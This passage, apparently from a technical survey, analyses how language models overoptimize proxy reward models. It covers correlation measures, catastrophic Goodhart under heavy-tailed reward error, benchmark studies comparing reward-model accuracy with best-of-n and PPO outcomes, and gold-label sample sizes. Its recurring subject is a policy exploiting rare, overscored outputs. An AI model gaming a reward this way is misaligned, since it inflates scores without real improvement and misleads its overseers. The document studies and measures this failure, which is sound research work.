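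Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem and the sharper bound require the Pearson correlation because their proofs use variances. A high Spearman coefficient cannot replace it. In the last column, the Spearman coefficient is 0.92, but the proxy does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a correlated proxy.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so it makes no difference whether C scores 3 or 30. With the 96% accurate proxy, the mean true reward rises from 0.48 for a single draw to 0.87 for n = 5. It then falls as C appears in more of the pools, and from n = 30 onward it is below the base policy's. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selected answers unchanged, so the base-policy bounds hold for best-of-n with whichever transformation gives the strongest guarantee.

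Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible *win rate* when the pairwise error is small. The win rate is the probability that a selected answer beats a fresh one from the base policy, with half credit for ties. They also show that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss in mean true reward, which depends on the size of the rewards. If C's true reward were −100 instead of −1, the pairwise error would still be 0.02 and best-of-5 would still have a 70% win rate, but its mean true reward would fall from 0.87 to about −4. For pass/fail rewards, maximizing the win rate also maximizes the mean true reward, because the win rate is a constant plus half the mean reward.

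Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal when people only compare answers, since comparisons do not determine a numerical true reward. This is reasonable for chat quality, but less so where one very bad answer outweighs many slightly better ones.

Policy-gradient training uses the size of the proxy scores as well as their order. When C's proxy reward is 3, the covariance under the base policy is 0.21, and a small tilt raises the mean true reward. Raising C's proxy reward to 30 changes the covariance to −0.19, and the true reward then falls from the first step. Size also mattered for the compressed gold reward that Razin and colleagues tested, which ranked outputs perfectly but trained the policy slowly.

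*ODIN* (2024) tests reward clipping, which replaces any score above a threshold c with c and any score below −c with −c. Clipping creates ties but never reverses the order of two scores. In training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method), well-chosen thresholds led to better answers at lengths close to the initial policy's. With another algorithm, a threshold of 1 was tight enough to hinder learning. Developers who clip or otherwise transform the scores should compute the Pearson correlation on the transformed scores, because the policy trains on those.

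### Heavy-tailed reward error

Raising C's score to 30 is a mild case of a more general problem, heavy-tailed error in the proxy. The error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. It is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection against such errors.

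Their construction takes all outputs with a proxy reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. This raises the mean proxy reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of those outputs. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. By shrinking the probability c/t more slowly than 1/t, one can make the mean proxy reward grow without limit at the same time. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero leaves its mean close to the base policy's. The result is a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

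The chi-squared divergence behaves very differently. Suppose the proxy scores follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but finite variance.

| Threshold | Original probability above it | New probability | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million | 0.4% | 3.4 | 0.06 | 14,000 |
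| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 13.7 | 0.0005 | 230 million |

As the KL divergence shrinks, the chi-squared divergence must grow very large, because the proxy gain in standard deviations can never exceed √χ². The base-policy theorems therefore remain valid when the variance is finite, but they do not certify these policies. If the variance of the error is infinite, the Pearson correlation does not exist and the theorems don't apply. Sample estimates then drift towards zero as the sample grows, even if the proxy ranks nearly every pair correctly.

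Rank measures are always defined, but they don't reflect the size of the errors. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy equals it, except that one output in a million, regardless of quality, gets 10,000 extra points. Accuracy is 99.9999% and the Pearson correlation is 0.10. A policy that produces those outputs one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats from the base policy, yet its mean proxy reward is 10 points higher and its mean true reward is unchanged. For this policy, the sharper base-policy bound gives a change in true reward of exactly zero, so the low Pearson correlation is an accurate warning. But a developer would rarely see the low correlation, because a sample of 10,000 base-policy outputs has only a 1% chance of containing a faulty score.

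Light-tailed errors don't cause this harm if they are also independent of the true reward. Tilting by the proxy multiplies each probability by exp(s · error) · exp(s · true reward). When the error and the true reward are independent, these factors act separately, so the true reward rises as it would if the policy were trained on it directly. The on-policy correlation then stays positive at every strength. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the mean true reward can grow without limit if its distribution has no upper bound. This requires tails thin enough for the tilted policy to exist at every strength, which is true of normal distributions but not exponential ones.

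Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the mean true reward returns to the base policy's if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. Converting the scores to ranks does not help here, because selection by threshold depends only on order, though it does help against the KL construction, which needs unbounded scores. They also warn that bounding a reward can itself misspecify it. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

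Two reward models were tested to see whether their errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. One was based on Pythia and has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. The tests also included a search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats, far less than ordinary selection would gain at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

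Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors are not independent of the true reward, and they show that an unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough. In their example, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. The Pearson correlation is 0.52. They state that raising the threshold sends the mean true reward to 0. The limit is actually 1, because the extreme proxy scores come from outputs near the upper edge of the noisy range, but optimizing harder still cannot raise the mean true reward past it.

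### Which measure best predicts the result of training?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compares the measures experimentally. The researchers fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized the same Llama model against every reward model, once by picking the best of 1,280 answers and once by PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of regret is the rise in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the rise from optimizing the gold reward, so higher is better.

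On the prompts and answers of RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

The researchers then sampled five responses to each prompt, computed several coefficients within each prompt and averaged each coefficient across prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each average with regret.

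| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

The standard deviations over resampled test sets range from 0.01 to 0.05, so the first four rows are practically equal. Most of the improvement over single pairs comes from having more responses. Xi's first place does not justify adopting it, because with five responses it gives the same value to a perfect ranking and a perfectly reversed one. The coefficients may also be similar because of how the proxies went wrong. Random label flips probably spread errors over many answers, whereas the measures give different results when a few rare answers get very high scores.

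More responses per prompt also helped when the total number of responses was fixed, though less so as the total grew. The researchers then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons that simulated, error-prone annotators could make, and used a sorting procedure to rank the responses. For best-of-n, more responses per prompt still helped, but with a small budget of comparisons they soon stopped helping. For PPO, they gave no significant advantage.

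The result about which model the responses come from is the most relevant to choosing between base and on-policy measurement. The researchers measured accuracy on responses from one model at a time.

| Source of responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the model later optimized) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
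| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

They conclude that sampling from the model one intends to optimize may not be necessary. But all of these responses came from models that had not yet been optimized against the proxies, so the experiment compares one base policy's outputs with those of other models and does not test measurement on the current policy's outputs during training. Even in this comparison, Llama's own responses gave the highest value for PPO, though the differences are small relative to the standard deviations.

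In another test, the researchers sorted many responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive pairs combined a response from near the top with one from the middle. They attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy towards responses with high gold reward. This suggests testing a proxy on the kind of output that training will produce, which is also the argument for on-policy measurement.

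The correlation also depends on the prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with regret on mathematics prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on any other category was at most 0.34. For PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts was only 0.15. In a separate set of runs, a moderate KL penalty made PPO more predictable. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, and was 0.63 at 0.10.

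The researchers also derive what accuracy should imply about true reward if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise both normal. On average, true reward then rises by ρ² points for each point of proxy reward above the mean. They computed the relation between ρ and accuracy numerically, but the formula for jointly normal rewards gives it directly. At 80% accuracy ρ is 0.81, so true reward rises on average by about 65% of any gain in proxy reward. Some of their proxies departed from this prediction. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

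Malik and colleagues found a similar difference between best-of-n selection and PPO. In their benchmark, a reward model is correct if it scores the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25%. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but were only a partial guide to PPO performance. PPO results could degrade significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even when the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

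### Harm-aware accuracy

Accuracy also gives every misranked pair the same weight. Shang and colleagues argue that some misrankings are harmless in policy-gradient training and that others help. An answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's average has a negative advantage, so training generally makes it less likely. Wrongly ranking such an answer above a better one therefore does little harm. If the better answer is only mediocre, the error can even help by preventing the stalling described earlier.

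Their *harm-aware accuracy* builds this into the count. For a prompt with one preferred answer and one or more rejected answers, the proxy counts as correct if

highest proxy reward of a rejected answer < max( proxy reward of the preferred answer, policy's mean proxy reward )

The mean comes from ten sampled answers per prompt and needs no gold labels. In the three-answer example, the harm-aware measure is also 96% under the base policy, because every misranked pair contains C, whose proxy reward of 3 is far above the mean of 0.52.

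Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table, derived from their published results, gives the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and the rise in gold reward. It also gives the share of the best achievable rise that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

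| Language model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helps for the two Llama models but not for the others. For Qwen, almost every error still counts, because few rejected answers score below the untuned model's average. With only 13 reward models, chance would often produce correlations of 0.3 in either direction, so there is little evidence for the improvement. Shang and colleagues describe the remaining correlations as weak. Weighting each example by how likely the policy was to write its answers did not help consistently. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, it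 correlated negatively with the rise in gold reward.

One of the 13 reward models, with 1.8 billion parameters, ranked 83% of the pairs correctly for each of the four language models. Training OLMo on it raised the gold reward more than training on any other reward model. But training the smaller Llama model on it lowered the gold reward by 1.9 points, while every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A separate language model preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original's in under 1% of cases. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 85%, close to the middle of the 13, so a developer could not have predicted the drop from either accuracy measure.

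## How many gold labels one estimate needs

Developers can get gold labels for only a sample of the policy's outputs, so the correlation they compute differs by chance from the correlation over all the outputs. If both rewards are normally distributed, a simple formula gives the likely size of this difference. Real gold labels violate the formula's assumptions in several ways, most of which increase the number of labels a developer needs.

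### Fisher's transformation

A sample correlation r can't exceed 1, so when the true correlation is high, estimates spread further below it than above it. The statistician Ronald Fisher removed this asymmetry by transforming r to

z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

For n labelled outputs with jointly normal rewards, z is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The range from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it, converted back to correlations, is a 95% confidence interval, which means it contains the true correlation in about 95% of samples. If 100 labels give r = 0.5, z is 0.55, the standard error is 0.10, and the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. A developer who uses one of the base-policy bounds should put the lower end of the interval into the formula.

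*Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) applies the same transformation to rank measures, with different standard errors. The last two columns give the number of labels needed for a 95% interval of a given total width when the coefficient is 0.5.

| Coefficient | Standard error of z | Labels for width 0.2 | Labels for width 0.1 |
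|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | √( 1 / (n − 3) ) | 219 | 867 |
| Spearman | √( (1 + r²/2) / (n − 3) ) | 246 | 975 |
| Kendall's tau | √( 0.437 / (n − 4) ) | 99 | 382 |

The Spearman formula works for coefficients below 0.95 in absolute value and the Kendall formula for those below 0.8. Kendall's tau appears to need far fewer labels only because its scale is different. A Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0.33, and estimating tau precisely enough to know the Pearson correlation to within 0.1 takes about 250 labels.

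### Labels for common questions

The table assumes independent outputs, normally distributed rewards and noiseless labels. Where the task is to tell two values apart, it gives the number of labels needed for *80% power*, meaning that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference 80% of the time.

| Task | Gold labels |
|---|---|
| Estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.1 | 219 |
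| Estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.05 | 867 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.3 from zero | 85 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.1 from zero | 783 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.05 from zero | about 3,140 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.5 at one checkpoint from 0.3 at another | about 275 at each |
| Estimate a pairwise accuracy of 75% to within 3 points | 800 labelled pairs |

Telling a correlation from zero requires its z to be about 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power. The number of gold labels needed is therefore n = (2.80/z)² + 3. For comparing two checkpoints, the difference between their z values takes the place of z, and the squared term doubles because both estimates are uncertain.

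A pairwise label carries less information than a numerical score. If the rewards are jointly normal, 75% accuracy corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.71, and a three-point difference in accuracy around that level corresponds to a difference of about 0.07 in correlation. About 220 scored outputs would give the same precision as 800 labelled pairs. This advantage depends on labellers scoring consistently, which can be harder than picking the better of two answers.

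The money and labor needed for each label vary greatly. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of writing by language models, paid experts $10 for nine scores, so 783 scores would cost about $870. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate computers, three annotators judged each recording and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours.

### The cost near the peak of the true reward

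For small correlations, z is almost equal to r, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/r², and halving the correlation quadruples it. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, gives the rule of thumb that 8/r² observations provide at least 80% power.

The on-policy correlation passes through zero where the true reward peaks, so determining its sign takes the most labels just when a developer is deciding whether to stop. In the three-answer example, the correlation falls from 0.29 at tilt strength 0.5 to 0.05 at strength 0.7, and the number of labels the formula gives for confirming that it is positive rises from about 90 to more than 3,000. No number of labels can establish a sign at the peak, because the correlation there is zero.

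However, detecting the decline late may sacrifice little true reward, because the true reward is nearly flat around its peak. At strength 1, the correlation is −0.32, and the mean true reward has fallen only from 0.577 to 0.556. By the same formula, detecting this correlation would take about 75 labels. A developer with a small budget can plan to detect the decline soon after the peak, as long as checkpoints are close together and the decline doesn't accelerate between them.

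### Comparing mean true reward instead

A more direct method is to label outputs from two checkpoints and compare their mean true rewards. If the means differ by Δ standard deviations, detecting the difference with 80% power takes 2 · (2.80/Δ)² labels at each checkpoint.

After a small tilted step, Δ is about r · √χ². With r = 0.1 and √χ² = 0.5, the mean true reward rises by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that rise by comparing means takes about 6,280 labels per checkpoint, or 12,500 in all, compared with 783 for the correlation. The correlation needs fewer labels because it also uses each labelled output's proxy score, which indicates whether training will make that output more common. A comparison of means doesn't use the scores, so the small shift has to be detected against the full spread of true reward.

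Comparing means takes fewer gold labels than estimating the on-policy correlation once the true reward has moved by more than 2r standard deviations. If the rewards are jointly normal and the policy is tilted, this happens at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Comparing means can also show whether the model is already worse than the base policy, which the on-policy correlation can't. In the three-answer example, about 40 labels from each of the base and optimized policies are enough. Developers who collect labels for correlations at several checkpoints can use the same labels to compare the means.

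The figure of 12,500 assumes that both checkpoints answer the same prompts, so that differences between prompts cancel out, with Δ measured in within-prompt standard deviations. If the checkpoints answered different prompts, and 81% of the variance in true reward were between prompts, as in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena labels, the figure would be about 66,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction from pairing free. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that, as a rule of thumb for pass/fail tests, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's results. Without pairing, the variance of the difference between two similar models would be about twice that, so pairing roughly halves the number of labels needed.

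Both also recommend averaging several answers per prompt, which suits automatic grading better than gold labels. In one of Miller's examples with 198 prompts, going from one answer to ten per prompt lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Labeling one answer each for ten times as many prompts takes the same number of labels and would lower it to 4.2 points. When every answer needs its own gold label, one answer per prompt from each checkpoint is the best design for comparing means.

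### Rare outputs and skewed rewards

All these numbers rely on rewards being normally distributed, an assumption that fails badly in the three-answer example. There, a sample of 100 base-policy outputs often contains no C, which makes the proxy look perfect, and samples that do contain C are hardly more reliable.

| Number of Cs among 100 outputs | Probability | Typical estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
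| 0 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.37 |

The true correlation is 0.73. Fisher's 95% interval contains it only when the sample has exactly one C, so the interval is right 37% of the time instead of 95%.

If an exploit doesn't appear among n independent labelled outputs, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on how common it can be. An exploit with probability q is absent from the sample with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. After 100 labels without an exploit, exploits could still make up 3% of outputs. If they were like answer C, the true correlation could be 0.37. If the proxy gave them 30 points instead of 3, the covariance could be negative. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit, a developer needs about 300 labels if it occurs once in a hundred outputs and three million if it occurs once in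 a million.

*Bootstrap* intervals don't assume a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws n outputs with replacement from the labelled sample, computes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* describes a sample of 17 observations with an outlier and a correlation of 0.49. The formula that assumes normality gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.79, while the bootstrap gives −0.19 to 0.87. A large gap between the two intervals suggests that the data violate the formula's assumptions.

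In the three-answer example, a sample with one C gives a bootstrap interval from about 0.35 to 1. Over all possible samples of 100, the bootstrap interval contains the true correlation a little over 60% of the time. Nearly all its failures come from samples without a C, since resampling draws only from the outputs already labelled.

A larger sample fixes missing outputs but not the error in Fisher's formula. Bonett and Wright warn that heavy tails can seriously distort the standard error when the correlation isn't zero, and they recommend rank measures if normality is doubtful. These have more reliable intervals, but they can't replace the Pearson correlation in the base-policy bounds.

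Even at zero correlation, the formula fails if the two rewards are dependent in some other way. The standard error of r is then √( E[p²t²] / n ), where p and t are the standardized rewards. The average E[p²t²] is 1 if the rewards are independent, but it is about 4.2 at the peak in the three-answer example because the rare answer C is extreme on both rewards. Telling a correlation of 0.05 from zero near that peak would therefore take about 13,000 labels instead of 3,140. The same correction raises the number of labels for strength 1 from 75 to about 160.

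### Noise in the gold labels

Two careful people often judge the same output differently. If a label equals the true reward plus noise that is unrelated to the proxy, the noise leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the standard deviation of the labels. The measured correlation is then

measured correlation = true correlation · √R

where R is the *reliability* of the labels, the share of their variance that comes from the true reward. The correlation between two independent labellers' scores estimates R. In *RAVEL*, it was 0.87, so a single rater's scores would lower a correlation of 0.5 to 0.47.

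Reliability depends on the policy, just as the correlation does. If training halved the spread of true reward while raters made errors of the same size, a reliability of 0.87 would fall to 0.63, and the same correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.40. This drop would add to any reduction that range restriction causes in the correlation itself. Developers therefore need to estimate reliability on the current policy's outputs.

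Pairwise judgements are often noisier. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

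If every labeller picks the better output with the same probability c and labellers err independently, two of them agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². A proxy with accuracy a then matches a single label with probability a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − c). Outputs from one trained policy can be especially hard to compare. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a base-policy summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from a single trained policy. By these formulas, a proxy with 80% accuracy on both kinds of pair would match one researcher's label 73% of the time on the easier pairs and 66% on the harder ones. A developer could mistake this difference for a decline in the proxy's accuracy.

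*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound on how well a model can predict their preferences. This bound is usually too low. If all pairs of reports were equally hard to judge, a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time. The limit would be 71.4% only if the experts always agreed on some pairs and guessed on the rest.

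If a single label has reliability R, averaging m labels per output raises the reliability to m·R / (1 + (m − 1)·R), but labeling more outputs is usually a better way to detect a correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and R is 0.5. With one label each, the developer needs about 170 outputs and 170 labels. With three labels each, the developer needs only about 114 outputs but about 340 labels. Repeated labels make sense when outputs are expensive to produce, as with long agent runs. Developers also need repeated labels on some outputs to estimate R.

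Dividing the measured correlation by √R corrects for the noise. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, points out that the usual confidence interval for the corrected value treats the reliability as known, although it is also an estimate. Moss's standard error includes both uncertainties. When only the gold labels need correcting, its square is

s_r² / R + r² · s_R² / (4R³)

where r is the measured correlation, and s_r and s_R are the standard errors of r and R. Suppose a developer measures a correlation of 0.35 on 400 outputs and estimates a reliability of 0.5 from 100 other outputs with two labels each. The corrected correlation is 0.49, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.64 instead of 0.37 to 0.62. The difference can be much larger. In Moss's simulations with heavy-tailed data, a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.6, the usual interval contained the true value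 in 52% to 82% of cases and the new one in 87% to 92%.

Moss's formula allows for noise in both variables, but developers shouldn't correct for faults in the proxy. Training maximizes the proxy score as it is, so the proxy's errors are part of what the correlation should measure. The correction also doesn't make the correlation's sign easier to determine, because it increases the standard error at least as much as the correlation.

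### Errors that labels share with the proxy

Gold labels that share the proxy's errors make the proxy look better than it is, whereas noise makes it look worse. Suppose labellers always mistake the harmful answer C for a good one and label it 1 instead of −1. The measured correlation under the optimized policy is then 0.53, while the true correlation is −0.85. Fewer mistakes can hide the decline at an earlier stage. At tilt strength 1, the measured covariance is zero if labellers misjudge C in 42% of cases, and positive if they do so more often.

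Such shared errors are likely when a reward model has learned from the people who later supply the gold labels, because it has learned their biases too. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries that labellers had edited to improve them. The reward model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. A separate group of human evaluators preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The shorter edits may have been smaller improvements, or people and the reward model may both have favoured length, the reward model more strongly.

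When labellers share a bias, more labels of the same kind don't help, because every label repeats the error. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out a shared bias, since the bias itself increases agreement. Correcting for noise makes the estimate worse, because it raises a correlation that is already too high. Only a different kind of judgement can reveal the bias, such as review by people with more time or expertise. The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, but discussion can also spread a mistaken view.

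### Several answers per prompt

The within-prompt correlation requires at least two labelled answers to each prompt. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe the same calculation for psychological experiments, with participants in place of prompts. They subtract each participant's averages from that participant's measurements and compute one correlation from the differences. With N prompts and k answers to each, the correlation has N·(k − 1) − 1 *degrees of freedom* (independent pieces of information about it), while an ordinary correlation from n outputs has n − 2.

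Treating repeated observations from the same person as independent can reverse the sign of a correlation. In one example, eleven people each completed four blocks of a visual search task. The within-person correlation between reaction time and accuracy was −0.41, but pooling all 44 blocks gave a correlation of +0.38, which appeared statistically significant.

Subtracting the averages leaves one fewer independent answer per prompt. Telling a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 from zero therefore takes about 1,560 labels with two answers per prompt, 1,040 with four and 890 with eight. With only two answers per prompt, developers should combine the data from all prompts before computing a Pearson correlation, because the coefficient for any single prompt is +1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

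These numbers assume the same correlation on every prompt, which favours many answers to few prompts. If the proxy works well on some prompts and badly on others, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty that more answers can't remove. Let v be the standard deviation of the correlation across prompts. For small correlations and equal spreads within each prompt, the variance of the estimate is approximately

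1 / (N · (k − 1)) + v² / N

For a fixed total of N·k labels, this is smallest at k = 1 + 1/v. With v = 0.3, about four answers per prompt is best, and detecting an average correlation of 0.1 takes about 1,330 labels. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also found, in its annotation-budget experiment, that adding more responses per prompt can stop helping.

Pooled correlations need a different adjustment because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. When the two rewards are unrelated and each prompt has k answers, the number of labels must grow by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)·b_P·b_T, where b_P and b_T are the shares of variance between prompts. With the shares from Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data and four answers per prompt, the factor is 2.8. Miller found a similar problem with average scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for shared passages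 raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A bootstrap can handle both problems if it resamples whole prompts with all their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The bootstrap in Bakdash and Marusich's software instead resamples observations within each participant. Resampling answers within each prompt in the same way would measure the uncertainty for those prompts, not for new ones.

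### Repeated checks during a run

A developer who tests the correlation at many checkpoints is likely to get a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 64% even if the correlation never changes. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.25% level keeps the overall probability below 5%, but telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3 then takes about 520 labels per checkpoint instead of 275.

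Checking the result while labels for a single checkpoint are still coming in also raises the false-alarm rate. If a developer tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 14%. The developer can instead choose a confidence interval width in advance and label until the interval is that narrow, as in *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients*, or use a stricter significance threshold for each test.

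When the policy changes slowly, combining neighbouring checkpoints reduces the number of gold labels each one needs. Wang compared two training runs on the same questions from a software benchmark. With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. For correlations, a developer can average the z values of several checkpoints, weighting each by n − 3. Five checkpoints with 58 labels each then give the same precision as one with 278, though a sudden reversal at the last checkpoint may not show in the average.

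Labellers' standards can also change during a long run, which would look like a change in the proxy. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between base-policy summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant, so they had little reason to suspect drift. These control comparisons use part of the same label budget. Automatic judges can make up for some of those labels, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still advises at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared.

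## Ways to need fewer gold labels

A developer who tests for a correlation of 0.1 at ten checkpoints needs nearly 8,000 gold labels in total, before allowing for noise and rare outputs. Labels from earlier policies, the proxy score of every output, and verdicts from a language model judge all cost much less. Each can replace some new gold labels, but only under conditions that training can break.

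### Reweighting labels from an earlier policy

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one policy from outputs that another policy wrote. Suppose a developer has gold labels on n base-policy outputs and wants the mean true reward of the current policy. Each output y gets the weight w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), and the estimate is

E_π[T] ≈ Σ w(yᵢ) · T(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ)

The correlation also needs weighted averages of P, P², T² and P · T. Both models can compute the probability of a stored text, so these averages require no new labels. Liu and colleagues use the same weighting to write the current policy's mean reward as an average over base-policy outputs.

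The cost is a larger variance. If each true reward has variance σ² around its mean, the weighted average has a variance of about σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². Under the base policy the average of w is 1 and the average of w² is Σ π(y)²/π₀(y), which equals 1 + χ². The variance is therefore σ² · (1 + χ²)/n, the same as for a plain average of

n / (1 + χ²)

fresh outputs. This number is the *effective sample size*. For the optimized policy in the three-answer example, 1 + χ² is 20.7, so 1,000 base-policy labels are worth about 48 labels on the policy's own outputs. About ten of the 1,000 labels are on answer C, and with a weight of 45 each, those ten carry 45% of the total weight.

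The formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged, so it gives only a rough estimate. An exact calculation for the example gives about 44 labels for the mean true reward and 68 for the covariance.

| Labels come from | Used for | 1 + χ² | Worth of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Optimized policy | 20.7 | 48 |
| Base policy | Tilted policy, strength 1 | 1.97 | 510 |
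| Tilted policy, strength 0.5 | Tilted policy, strength 1 | 1.18 | 850 |
| Tilted policy, strength 0.5 | Tilted policy, strength 0.74 | 1.03 | 970 |
| Any policy | Best of 4 of its outputs | 2.29 | 440 |
| Any policy | Best of 1,000 of its outputs | 500 | 2 |

The last two rows use the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n selection, for which 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. This is why HedgeTune can use base-policy labels when n is small.

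Pairwise labels lose their value faster because the weight of a pair is the product of two ratios. For a single prompt, this squares 1 + χ², and 1,000 labelled pairs from the base policy are worth about two pairs from the optimized policy.

### How far the policy can move

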